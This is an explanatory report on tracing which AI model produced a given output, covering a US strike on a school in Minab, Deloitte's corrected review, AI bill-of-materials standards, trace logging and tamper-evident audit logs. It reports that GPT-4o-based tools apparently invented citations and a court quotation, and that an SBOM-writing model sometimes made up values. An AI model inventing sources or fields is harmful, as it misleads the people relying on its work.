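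The audit also found that only one of the ten agencies had considered AI in its procurement documents and contracts, which may be a larger part of the explanation. An agency that did not ask for a list of models when it bought a system may have no right to one later, so the supplier can refuse to provide it or charge for it. The auditors also reviewed 15 AI projects and found that two had never gone through the state's assessment, because they predated it. A register that depends on formal assessment will tend to miss the oldest systems, whose original builders are also the most likely to have left.

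### The strike on a school in Minab

An inventory of Maven would have included Claude on 28 February 2026, when a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. That was the first day of the US campaign and the day after Hegseth announced the ban. Amnesty International reported that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 120 children. Its investigation and several others concluded that the missile was probably an American-made Tomahawk.

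People have since asked whether Claude had a part in it, which is a question of execution attribution.

US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven was their targeting platform. Stanley confirmed in March that the military was using Anthropic's products in its operations in Iran. Claude's role there is less certain. A source whom CBS News described as directly familiar with Claude's military uses said that it mainly sifted large numbers of intelligence reports, summarising findings and picking out relevant information. The Next Web describes a more direct role, in which Maven uses Claude and other AI tools to generate targets, rank them and help match weapons to them. That description doesn't separate the tools, so it does not establish which of them proposed any particular target.

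Nobody has publicly shown that Claude handled a request about the school, and Anthropic cannot say whether it did. "We don't have access to, we don't know exactly how these models were used," its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June. He added that he thought the company's principle that a human makes the final decision had been obeyed. The Next Web objected that these statements are hard to reconcile, because someone who does not know how a model was used cannot know whether a human decided. The objection seems right about the Minab strike. Amodei may have been relying on the military's general account of how it works, which is evidence about its procedures but only weak evidence about what happened that morning.

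When an agency rents a model over the internet, as in the benefit case, the provider may keep its own record of the request, which an investigator can compare with the agency's. Amodei says Anthropic cannot see the military's use in this way. The Pentagon therefore probably holds any detailed records of the requests, and Palantir may too. Both have reasons to be careful about what they release.

*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reported in September that Palantir denies its software was to blame and says there is no evidence of a fault in it. Sankar has argued more generally that AI does not pick targets and that targeting is a process. According to Stan, he also said that planning a day of 1,000 strikes used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours.

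Sankar meant this as praise, but four hours for 1,000 strikes is about 14 seconds each. That pace suggests that one planner would have little time to notice that a building had become a school. It does not show that anyone approved the school in 14 seconds, because other people may check a target before and after that planning. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, the programme behind the platform, has raised a similar worry. "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" he asked at a Stanford workshop.

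The Pentagon has released very little information. Hegseth promised a "thorough probe" in March. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that the department had not publicly accepted responsibility by June or released its findings by 26 November. US officials cited in press reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. If the intelligence was outdated, the main error may have been in Maven's data before any language model read it, and a different model could have passed it on just as easily. Establishing that would require records of which data the system showed for this target, which models processed the data, and what the analysts saw before they approved the strike. Those records would also show whether Claude ran at all.

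### Deloitte's corrected report

In one Australian case, the public did learn the name of the model. The country's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. After the department published the review in July 2025, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist, including a book attributed to a law professor. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

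Deloitte corrected the review and agreed to return part of its fee, the Associated Press reported in October 2025. The new version added a disclosure that Deloitte had used a set of tools based on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, accessed through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The department had licensed the tools and hosted them in its own Azure account.

Several things made this possible. The errors were in a public document, so a reader with the right knowledge could check a citation without access to Deloitte's computers. Once Rudge had found them, Deloitte had to explain itself to a client that could ask for its money back. The explanation was easy to give because a known team had written the review with tools that ran in the client's own account, so both sides could find out what the tools were. There was also no router choosing among several companies' models for each answer.

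The disclosure gives the model's product name but not its version, and OpenAI released several dated versions of GPT-4o that did not all behave alike. Readers also have to trust Deloitte's account, since the company published no logs of its prompts or the model's responses. The disclosure does not establish that GPT-4o invented the citations, either. That is the most likely explanation, because language models are known for that kind of error, but an employee could have used another chatbot unofficially, and the finished text would look the same.

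The claimant in the benefit case has fewer of these advantages. The summary that left out the doctor's remark is in a private file, so a stranger cannot notice the omission, and the claimant can notice it only if the agency sends the summary with the refusal. The caseworker did not choose the summary model, and could not make a disclosure like Deloitte's without asking the integrator which model had summarized the letter.

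## What do bills of materials and provenance standards record about AI models?

If the caseworker asks the integrator which models are in the benefit system, the integrator could reply with a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of software components. An AI SBOM, which many engineers call an AIBOM, also lists models and datasets. Cybersecurity agencies published two sets of guidance on these lists in 2026.

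### How an SBOM works

Most programs contain other programs. The integrator's software might use a library that reads PDF files, and that library might use another one to decompress data. An SBOM lists the name, version and producer of each component and shows which component includes which. The integrator can search it for a component several layers down that none of its staff deliberately chose.

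Security teams use SBOMs mainly when someone discovers a flaw. In 2024 an engineer found a backdoor that an anonymous contributor had hidden in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. An agency with SBOMs for all its software could have searched them for those two versions and quickly learned which systems to repair. Without SBOMs, it would have had to ask each supplier, as the Pentagon's contractors had to do about Claude.

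The current baseline is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published in July 2026 with 17 partner organisations. Nine of its 17 data fields describe the SBOM itself, including its author and date, and the other eight describe each component. Additions since the 2021 edition include a hash, a short value computed from a file that changes if the file changes. Every new release of the software should have a new SBOM. An author who leaves something out should state whether the information is unknown or withheld.

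CISA applies these fields to AI because AI is software, but it adds no AI-specific fields. For those, it refers readers to guidance the G7 countries had published two months earlier.

### The G7's minimum elements

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group wrote *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* between August 2025 and February 2026. In its announcement, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency ANSSI credits its Italian and German counterparts with negotiating the text. The guidance groups 50 elements into seven clusters.

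| Cluster | Elements | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The SBOM itself, including its author, date and signature |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole AI system, its components and the data flows between them |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, training, limitations and licence |
| Dataset properties | 10 | The origin, content and sensitivity of the data |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
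| Security properties | 4 | Protective controls, certifications and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security measurements and operating figures such as uptime |

Several elements in the models cluster help to identify a model. The name is the one the producer gave the model, and the identifier is a key that software can use to find it in a database. The version distinguishes the model from earlier ones, and the timestamp gives the date of its latest update. The hash, computed from the weights or another model file, is the most exact of these elements because two different sets of weights will in practice never have the same hash.

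The producer element can hold several names, since one company may train a model and another may adapt it. CISA's general list allows only one producer per component. The G7's model description also covers lineage, the earlier models from which a developer made this one. When an MP asked British departments about Chinese open-weight models, lineage records would have helped them answer, because the records could show that a product with a new name was based on such a model.

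Two system-level elements are relevant to routing. "System components" lists the models, databases and other tools in the system. "System data flow" describes how data moves between them, including calls to outside services. The integrator could use "System data flow" to record the routes a letter can take, but not which one a particular letter took.

### When the author doesn't know

The G7 text has two weak points for identifying a model. An author without access to the model file "should indicate the value is unknown" in the hash field. The author should also mark the version as unknown if the producer doesn't give one.

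Both instructions are sensible, since the alternative is to guess, but the first applies to every model that customers can reach only through a provider's interface. The integrator exchanges text with the provider's servers, but the weights never leave those servers, so the integrator has no file to hash. Most of the leading commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google work this way. The integrator can therefore compute a hash for an open-weight model it runs itself, but not for these hosted models, which are harder to identify by other means.

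If a provider published a hash of each version's weights, customers could tell when it had announced different weights under an old name. They still could not check that the server answering their request was using the announced weights. That would require something like the hardware attestation discussed later in the report.

Because CISA distinguishes between unknown and withheld data, it matters who writes the SBOM. A provider can compute the hash of its own weights, so if it left the hash out of an SBOM it wrote, it would have to mark the hash as withheld. CISA says customers may treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential data. If the integrator writes the SBOM, "unknown" is the correct entry and nobody appears to be withholding anything. An agency that wants hashes should therefore ask for the providers' own SBOMs as well as the integrator's.

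The version field can also be misleading when it is filled in. An integrator could enter an alias such as "mistral-medium-latest", or the "1" that Microsoft lists as the version of several models. Neither entry would identify which weights were in use on a given day.

The integrator also might not know when to issue a new SBOM, because its own software did not change when the scorer's provider began moving its alias on 1 March. CISA notes a related problem with online services, which can change so often that a new SBOM for each change might overwhelm both the companies sending SBOMs and the customers receiving them.

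The G7 guidance is voluntary, but the law firm Morgan Lewis suggests in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that it may influence procurement and suppliers' contracts. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) argues that a list nobody has to follow can hardly serve as a minimum, and that elements such as "security controls" are too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. This criticism comes from a supporter of SBOMs, as Friedman led much of the US government's work on them.

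The working group considered an element for a system's autonomy, or how far it makes decisions itself, but left it out. It noted that countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety requirements. Without it, two agencies in the benefit case could have the same models, versions and hashes in their SBOMs even if one has a caseworker review each of the scorer's ratings and the other automatically sends refusals below a certain rating.

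### SPDX and CycloneDX

The G7 guidance covers what to record, and data formats determine how to record it so that software can read it. The two widely used formats are SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) makes version 1.7 of CycloneDX a formal standard.

CycloneDX records a model as a component of type "machine-learning-model". OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, uses Qwen-7B as an example, an open-weight model from Alibaba on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The example's version field contains a 40-character code that identifies one exact state of the online folder holding the model's files. Anyone can use the code to download the same files years later, if the folder still exists.

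The guide also covers copies of a model at different numerical precisions. The Hugging Face folder for another Qwen model contains several compressed copies of it, and an SBOM can list each file as a separate component. An agency could see from the SBOM whether its integrator had chosen an 8-bit copy.

SPDX has an AI profile, a set of fields for AI systems and models. According to *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, every entry needs a supplier, a download location, a version, a purpose and a release time. A rented model, unlike a published one, has no download location. The profile adds two conformance rules, both about licences, according to SPDX's *AI* page. Unlike the G7 list, the profile has an optional field for autonomy.

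Both formats rely on what the author enters. In SPDX AI's minimal example, a model called "sentiment-classifier" has the version "1.1.2". A program can check that the version field contains text, but it cannot tell from the SBOM whether that text matches the weights on a server.

Newer versions of the formats cover services and behaviour more fully. SPDX (2026) released a candidate for version 3.1 in January that extends the format to services, among other things. The next version of CycloneDX records declared behaviour, which is what an AI agent may do, separately from observed behaviour, which is what the delivered system does. It also records who made each claim and the evidence for it. OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* gave autumn 2026 as the release date and December as the expected date of Ecma's approval.

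With those additions, the integrator could record that the router sent letters to three different models during testing, and an auditor could add a conflicting observation under its own name. This would describe the system better than a list of parts, but it still would not record what happened to a particular letter on 3 March.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets a reader check that the holder of a particular key signed a file and that the file has not changed since, but it does not prove that the contents are true. The same applies to CISA's new field for the SBOM author's signature, and CISA's minimum elements do not include checks on accuracy and completeness. An integrator could therefore validly sign an SBOM that omits the fallback model.

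A publisher can also sign the model. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a tool that computes a hash of every file in a model and signs the list of hashes. Anyone who downloads the model can compute the hashes again and compare them with the signed list. A match shows that the files are the ones the publisher signed, but not that the model is good. If the integrator ran the screening filter on its own servers, checked the signature each time it loaded the model and kept the results, it would have good evidence of which filter weights were running on 3 March. It could not do this for the rented summary models.

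Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) sets rules for how people make software. Its central document, the provenance, identifies a file by its hash and records the process that produced it. The first level requires only that the provenance exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it, and the third adds stronger protection against tampering during the build.

in-toto, a related framework, covers a whole series of steps. Whoever carries out a step signs a record of the files that went in and the files that came out. A reader can then check that the output of one step was the input to the next, for example from data cleaning to training to compression. *AIBoMGen* (2026) applies the idea to AI by generating a signed AI SBOM, with hashes and in-toto records, while a model is being trained. The paper points out that developers write ordinary model cards by hand, so nobody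 can guarantee that these are complete or accurate.

Such records could show that the small summary model came from a particular training run in 2025. An investigator who suspects that someone tampered with the weights would want this information. But the records would not show which letters the model summarised.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) standard is closer to what the claimant needs, because it labels an output. Software attaches a signed record to an image, video or document. The record can state that AI generated the content, name the program used and list earlier files that went into it. A hash ties the record to the content, which makes later edits detectable. A valid record proves that the signer made those statements about that file. The record may name only a product, leaving the model's version unknown.

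The labels are also easy to lose. A screenshot or copied paragraph normally lacks the label, so a missing label does not show that a person wrote something. In the benefit case, the summary is a few paragraphs of text that one program passes to another, and it would keep its label only if every program along the way preserved it. The agency could label the refusal letter itself, but the software that produced the letter would then sign the label, and that software might have no record of which model wrote the summary.

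### How complete and accurate are AI SBOMs?

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran the largest test so far in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*. They used a tool from OWASP to generate an AI SBOM for each of the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The tool also scores each SBOM out of 100. It multiplies the share of fields completed in each of five categories by that category's weight, adds the results and deducts a penalty if important fields are missing.

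The mean score was 54.31, and none of the SBOMs scored above 68.7. The average points by category show where the gaps were.

| Category | Share of fields filled | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 100% | 20.0 of 20 |
| Metadata | 40% | 8.0 of 20 |
| Basic component information | 82% | 16.4 of 20 |
| Model card | 20% | 5.9 of 30 |
| External references | 68% | 6.8 of 10 |

These points add up to about 57, and the penalties account for the rest of the difference. Every SBOM gave the model's name, version and identifier. Only 39 percent included any information about datasets, and 17 percent described technical limitations. These SBOMs are therefore strongest on identity, the part that matters most for tracing. But all the models were public, and Hugging Face automatically keeps a code for each state of a model's files. The rented models in the benefit case would probably score worse.

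A filled field may also be useless. Almost all the SBOMs had a description of the model, but only 211 of them, or 0.22 percent, had one with any meaningful content. Erfan and colleagues did not check the version field for meaningful content, and the score measures completeness, not accuracy. Some information may be missing because the tool failed to extract it. None of the 97,940 SBOMs stated an intended use, although many developers describe one in their model cards.

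There is less evidence on accuracy. *AIGen* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to write parts of an AI SBOM from a project's code and records. Its developers tried it on eight open-source projects and rated 59 percent of the 124 fields as perfect and 32 percent as good, with minor omissions. The language model occasionally made things up, and an invented version number would be hard to spot because it would look like any other. The results are promising for a first attempt, but the test was small and the developers graded their own tool.

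Ordinary SBOMs have had longer to mature than bills of materials for AI, but their accuracy is still a problem. According to *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026), most studies that evaluate SBOM generation tools report inaccuracies. The survey also covers research into how much the SBOMs from different tools differ for the same project.

Models from outside suppliers are particularly hard to document automatically. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) reports a 2024 trial at a large multinational software company in which web scraping and outside databases filled 40 percent of the fields for such models. For the remaining 60 percent, someone would have to ask the supplier or write "unknown".

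AIROM, a small open-source scanner, can find some rented models by searching the integrator's code for the names of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and for the commands that call them. It could find a model's alias but not the version the alias refers to, and it could miss a model if a gateway, rather than the code, supplies the provider's name for it.

Few organisations seem to publish AI SBOMs yet. In *Are AIBOMs Welcome?*, Nocera, Romano and colleagues (2026) offered ready-made ones to popular AI projects on Hugging Face through 278 proposed changes. Few owners accepted, and organisations were less likely to accept than individual users. However, Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to make AI SBOMs internally, possibly because it expects the government to require them.

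### The benefit system's SBOM

Suppose the integrator wrote an AI SBOM for the benefit system on 2 March 2026, the day before the refusal. A shortened version might look like this, with "integrator" listed as the producer of the two parts it built and runs.

| Component | Producer | Version | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor, old | Company A | 4.0 | Unknown |
| Extractor, new | Company A | 4.1 | Unknown |
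| Router | Integrator | 5.2 | b04a… |
| Large summary model | Company B | 2025-11-04 | Unknown |
| Small summary model | Company B | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fallback summary model | Company C | 2025-08-20 | Unknown |
| Screening filter | Integrator | 2.3 | 7c1e… |
| Scorer, old | Company D | 2025-09-15 | Unknown |
| Scorer, new | Company D | 2026-02-10 | Unknown |

The data-flow entry would add the order in which text passes through these parts.

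The claimant's lawyer wants to know which model summarised the letter on 3 March. The SBOM narrows the answer to three models from two companies but does not show which one was used. Listing exact versions and hashes in every row would not help, because no row refers to a claim.

If the SBOM is complete, the lawyer can still rule out any model missing from it as the source of the summary, and knows which companies to ask for records. CISA wants SBOMs to be thorough enough that a customer can similarly rule out a newly discovered flaw if the affected component isn't listed. A conclusion about 3 March also depends on the SBOM having been up to date that day.

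People developed SBOMs to find vulnerable components across many systems, so their defenders could fairly say that finding the model behind one letter was never the purpose. If Company B announced that its small summary model drops remarks about standing, every agency with an AI SBOM could search for that model and learn whether it was affected. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that an AIBOM cannot fully capture a system's state or behaviour "at a particular moment in time".

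An SBOM can still help trace a single decision if a log refers to it. Each CycloneDX document has a serial number and a version number, and each component in it can have its own reference. The integrator's log for 3 March could record those three values next to the claim number. An investigator could then look up the model's producer, licence and lineage in the SBOM, so the log would not need to repeat them for every letter. The log could also reveal an error in the SBOM. If it included a fourth summary model, the agency would know the SBOM was incomplete. Friedman and Leiserson argue that such a deviation could be a breach of contract on its face.

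For this to work, the agency has to keep the SBOM that was current on 3 March after newer ones replace it, which may not happen by default. Nocera, Romano and colleagues found in *On the adoption of software bill of materials in open-source software projects* (2025) that fewer than half of the projects they analysed kept their SBOMs under version control or included them in public releases. The entry that the log points to also has to be informative. If the log shows that the small model summarised the letter, the investigator can learn from the model's entry that Company B made it, but not which version it was, because the version and the hash are both marked "unknown".

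## What must a log contain to show which model answered?

An entry in the integrator's SBOM helps explain the refusal only if a log connects that entry to the claimant's letter. The log is rarely a single file. The letter passed through software at the agency, the integrator, the gateway and three model providers, and each may have kept its own records.

Engineers connect such records in a trace, the linked log entries for one request as it passes through a system. Each entry, called a span, covers one operation, such as the call to the summary model. It records when the operation began, how long it took and details such as the model's name.

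### Joining the logs

When the agency's case system receives the letter, it creates a trace identifier, a random number so long that no two requests will share one. It stores this number next to the claim number, so the providers never need to see the claim number. It then sends the letter on with the trace identifier and an identifier for its own span. The integrator's software records both identifiers, opens a new span, and passes the trace identifier and the new span's identifier to the next program. If every program does this, an investigator can collect all the spans with the same trace identifier and see which call led to which.

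The web standards body W3C has defined a header called traceparent for this purpose. It holds a version number, a trace identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits, a span identifier of 16 digits and two digits for flags. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, already accepts and forwards the header in a tracing service in open beta, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Traces Turns the Proxy Layer into OpenTelemetry Spans* (2026).

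If one program drops the identifier, the spans can end up in separate traces, according to *Help us stabilize environment variable context propagation* (2026) from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for logs and traces. Suppose the gateway drops the header before calling Company B, which runs the summary models. Company B's server then starts a new trace, and its log shares no number with the integrator's. An investigator would have to match the entries by time. If the gateway sends Company B 40 requests a second for all its customers, and the two companies' clocks may differ by two seconds either way, about 160 of Company B's entries could belong to the letter. The length of the text would rule out most of them, but the agency would have only a probable match.

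The integrator can protect itself by also saving the identifier that Company B returns with each response. Company B can then use the identifier to look up the entry directly, if the gateway passed it back.

Some software ignores incoming trace identifiers by design. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can pass a trace identifier to the commands it runs, but its interactive sessions ignore any identifier they receive, according to Anthropic. A staff member's work in such a session would therefore start a separate trace.

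Many systems also keep only a sample of their traces. An engineer looking for slow servers can learn enough from one request in a hundred, but the claimant needs the trace of one particular letter. Smarter sampling rules don't fully solve this, because software often decides whether to keep a span when the span begins, when only the requested model is known. A rule to keep every request that a fallback answered can be applied only after the response arrives. For decisions about people's benefits, the simplest policy is to keep every trace.

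### The model requested and the model returned

Programs can share a trace identifier and still describe a model call in incompatible ways. OpenTelemetry therefore publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names and meanings for the fields in a span. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has one field for the model that the software requested and another for the model that generated the response. When a vendor supplies the model, the second field must hold "the exact name of the model actually used". The database company Greptime (2026) gives the example of a program that requests "gpt-4o" and gets a response from "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", where a log with only the requested name would omit the date.

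The conventions set a requirement level for each field, and the levels don't match what an investigator needs.

| Field | Requirement level |
|---|---|
| Operation, such as chat | Required |
| Provider name | Required |
| Model requested | Required if available |
| Model returned | Recommended |
| Provider's identifier for the response | Recommended |
| Temperature and other sampling settings | Recommended |
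| System prompt, input text and output text | Opt-in |

The conventions list the returned model as "recommended", which means that software should include it when it can easily get the value. A program can therefore follow the conventions and still leave out the most important field for showing which model answered.

The provider name is required, but it can be wrong. Many companies let customers reach their models through OpenAI's interface and software library, so a program that watches the library may record OpenAI as the provider of another company's model. In the benefit case, a log could name OpenAI as the provider for a summary that Company B's model wrote. OpenTelemetry acknowledges this problem and suggests checking the model names and the server's address.

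The field names could also still change. Of the fields for a model call, OpenTelemetry marks only the error type, server address and server port as stable, and everything specific to AI has the status "Development". In June 2026 the project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository, which had no official release by 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). Wang, who writes for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, still recommends adopting the conventions and tracking the version in use. Two programs in one system can easily use different versions, because OpenTelemetry tells developers of older logging software not to switch to newer field names by default. An investigator who searches years of logs for the current field name could miss every entry recorded under an older one.

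Other software has not followed the conventions at all. Drupal's *Align ai_observability OTel emission to GenAI semantic conventions* describes a logging module for Drupal, an open-source system for running websites. The module used its own field names, including "model", which didn't show whether the field held the model requested or the model returned. The developers propose recording the standard fields alongside the old ones.

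### Agents and routers

The span types in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include ones for creating an agent, calling it, running a workflow, planning, and executing a tool, but none for a router's choice of model.

Gateway companies fill this gap with their own fields. TrueFoundry records load balancing and guardrails, its term for screening filters, only under its own names because the conventions have no equivalent. Its gateway can add the standard AI fields, but they are off by default. An agency that changed gateways could keep its standard fields but lose the ones that explain the routing.

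An investigator can often infer a fallback from the order of the spans. In TrueFoundry's example, a failed call to one provider appears next to the successful call to another. This works only if the gateway records each attempt separately. If it combines both attempts in one span, the log may contain only the name of the model that answered.

Even a good gateway log covers only what passes through the gateway. Wang points out that it misses planning, document retrieval and tool use inside the application, and any model call that bypasses the gateway. In the benefit case, the integrator runs the screening filter on its own servers, so a gateway log could look complete but omit the filter.

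### What the provider sends back

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each return a model name and an identifier with a response. OpenAI's chat interface has also returned a "system fingerprint", a code for the server configuration behind the model. If the fingerprint changes, a developer can tell that something on OpenAI's side has changed, but not what.

Cloud routers report their choice of model in different places. Microsoft's Foundry router names the model in the reply's ordinary model field. Amazon's Bedrock prompt router, when called through the Converse interface, names it in a separate trace section, which software that keeps only the answer would discard.

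Providers have begun to offer fuller records. In October 2026 Anthropic opened a public beta that sends traces of model calls, tool use and agents' steps to a customer's own monitoring software, with timings, token counts and identifiers. The traces follow OpenTelemetry's conventions, according to Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026). For direct requests to a model, a customer must first set a destination for them. If the small summary model were Claude, the agency would have to ask the integrator, which would hold the account, to send it the traces. The beta also opened seven months too late to cover the refusal on 3 March.

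Customers may have to check more than one place for usage figures. According to AWS, Anthropic's platform on Amazon's cloud does not publish figures for each workspace to CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service. Customers can get request volumes and figures for each model from Anthropic instead. These totals can reveal errors in a log, though they cannot identify which model produced a particular letter. If the integrator's log shows 400 requests to the small model on 3 March and Company B's figures show none, either the log or the figures are wrong.

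The returned model name is only the provider's claim, however detailed the reply is. The provider's server adds the name to the response, and could add the same name after running a compressed copy or another model. Later sections cover ways to check the claim, but some errors are visible in the log itself. For example, if the returned name always matches the requested one, even for an alias whose provider normally returns a dated version, the gateway may be copying the request into the reply.

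### A complete record of the refusal

The following table gives a full record for the benefit case. It assumes the extractor and scorer are generative models, which OpenTelemetry's conventions cover. All the spans share one trace identifier. A dagger marks details that software following those conventions would omit unless somebody switched them on or added them.

| Time | Operation | Model requested | Model returned | Other details |
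|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:42:03 | Company A's model extracts the text | extractor-latest | extractor-4.0 | Hashes of the scanned letter and the extracted text† |
| 10:42:06 | Router chooses a summary model | None | None | Router version 5.2†; candidates large and small†; difficulty score 0.31, below the limit of 0.40 for the small model† |
| 10:42:07 | Company B's model writes the summary | summary-small | summary-small | Response identifier; temperature 0.2; hashes of the prompt and all settings†; version of the agency guidance that the software retrieved†; no fallback† |
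| 10:42:10 | Filter checks the summary | filter-2.3 | filter-2.3 | Hash of the weights, 7c1e…†; summary passed† |
| 10:42:11 | Company D's model rates the claim, first attempt | scorer-latest | None | Timed out after 5 seconds |
| 10:42:16 | Company D's model rates the claim, second attempt | scorer-latest | scorer-2026-02-10 | Response identifier; rating of 41, below the pass mark of 50† |
| 14:05:30 | Caseworker decides | None | None | Opened the summary and rating†; did not open the letter in the case system†; signed the refusal† |

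The integrator would also record the serial number and version of the SBOM in force that morning, which default logging omits too.

This log narrows the 12 possible paths to one, which runs through the old extractor, the small summary model and the new scorer. Only 5.6 percent of letters (0.80 × 0.10 × 0.70) take this path. An investigator who assumed that each step used its most common model would have been wrong about the summary.

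The log still does not fully identify the small model, since Company B returned the same undated name that the integrator requested. The integrator could not have fixed this by being more careful, because only Company B knew which weights had the name "summary-small" on 3 March.

Despite the timeout, Company D's first server may still have finished rating the claim, possibly with the old version and a different result. The integrator's record shows that only the second attempt's rating reached the caseworker.

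The router's entry contains the letter's score and a limit, which are enough to explain why the software picked the small model but not why the letter scored 0.31.

A hash of the prompt can confirm that a saved copy is the text the model received, but nobody can turn the hash back into text. The agency therefore also needs to keep the letter, the extracted text, the prompt and the summary. An investigator could then see at which step the doctor's remark about standing disappeared.

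The last span is the easiest to forget, because monitoring software normally stops recording when the models finish. Even with that span, the log records only what the caseworker did in the case system, not whether they read a paper copy of the letter or opened the summary without reading it.

### Showing that nobody altered the log

After an appeal, the integrator might want the log to look different. A hash chain makes later changes detectable. The software computes a hash of the first record, then computes each later hash from the new record together with the previous hash. If rₙ is record number n and H is the hash function, then

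hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁).

If someone edits the router's entry, the second of seven, its hash and the five after it no longer match. Deleting or reordering entries in the middle has the same effect.

The integrator could get around this by editing the entry and recomputing every later hash. To prevent that, it has to regularly send the latest hash to someone outside its control. A timestamping service can sign the hash together with the time without seeing the records. Anyone who later recomputes the chain can compare it with the signed hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring agents' audit trails on a blockchain for this purpose.

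The integrator can still alter anything it has logged since the last timestamp. If it sends a hash every midnight, it has until midnight to change the morning's records. In 1997, the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described a partial remedy called forward integrity. The logging software protects each period's records with a secret key, derives a new key for the next period and erases the old one. An intruder who steals today's key cannot use it to forge yesterday's entries. The method does not protect against an integrator that secretly kept a copy of the first key.

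A tribunal may need only one claimant's record, but checking a long chain from that record to the next signed hash involves other claimants' entries. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For four records with hashes a, b, c and d, the software computes H(a, b) and H(c, d), then combines the results into a single root and sends the root for a timestamp. To prove that the third record was in the log, the agency discloses the record, d and H(a, b). The tribunal can compute the root from these and compare it with the signed one. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

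These methods show that nobody altered a record after the timestamp, but not that the record was true when the software wrote it. If the gateway copied the alias into the field for the returned model, the chain would preserve the error. The chain would also show no gap if the software never wrote a record. Comparing the integrator's log with Company B's could reveal either fault, because Company B has no reason to make the same mistake.

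Keeping a secure log adds little delay. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking an agent's actions before it carried them out and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model often takes seconds to answer. Weak security around the log may be a bigger problem. The paper also reports 617 security problems in six prominent open-source projects and concludes that many projects do not meet even basic conditions for auditability. An intruder who controls the logging software can write false records that enter the chain like any others.

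### Audit trails for longer tasks

Research on audit trails has moved from single model calls to whole systems. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single tamper-evident ledger for events during fine-tuning, deployment and monitoring, and presents a working prototype in Python. An investigator could use such a ledger to trace a model from its fine-tuning to the answer it gave. The paper leaves open how many parties can securely write to one ledger at scale, which is the main difficulty in the benefit case, where six organisations would have to contribute. The paper also calls for studies of how auditors and regulators would use the records.

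Agents create a further problem because they may rewrite text as they carry it from one step to the next. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines the harness, the code around a model that manages its memory and tools, and finds that this is where audit evidence is "produced or lost". According to the paper, the harness can let in unchecked content, lose details when it rewrites text, or fail to restore everything after an interruption. Suppose an agent reads the doctor's letter and later shortens its notes to save space. If the notes no longer include the remark about standing, an accurate log of the next model call would not show that the remark had ever been there. The paper proposes hash-chained records at each of eight transfers between four stores of information in the harness.

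When logs are missing, some evidence may survive elsewhere. In controlled experiments, Nian and colleagues partly recovered information about responsibility without conventional logs. Such partial information might help a developer decide where to look, but it is a poor substitute for a log when a claimant's income depends on the answer.

### From a sequence to a chain of dependence

A trace shows what ran and in what order, but not always which text went into which step, particularly when several models work in parallel. The W3C's PROV data model, a standard since 2013, describes those dependencies. It uses named relations to connect three kinds of thing: entities, such as a letter or a summary; activities, such as writing the summary; and agents, which can be people, organisations or software.

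| PROV relation | Example from the benefit case |
|---|---|
| used | The summarising step used the extracted text |
| wasGeneratedBy | The summary came from the summarising step |
| wasDerivedFrom | The summary derives from the doctor's letter |
| wasAssociatedWith | Company B's small model had a role in the summarising step |
| actedOnBehalfOf | The caseworker acted for the agency |

An investigator can follow these relations back from the refusal to the letter. They can also trace forward from the small model to every summary it wrote, and from those summaries to the claims they affected. The integrator needs this forward trace if it discovers a fault.

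PROV leaves some choices to whoever writes the record. The integrator could describe the small model as an agent with a role in the summary, or as an entity that the summarising step used, like a reference book. The two descriptions contain the same facts but have different implications for responsibility. The wasDerivedFrom relation also doesn't record how much of the letter's content the summary kept.

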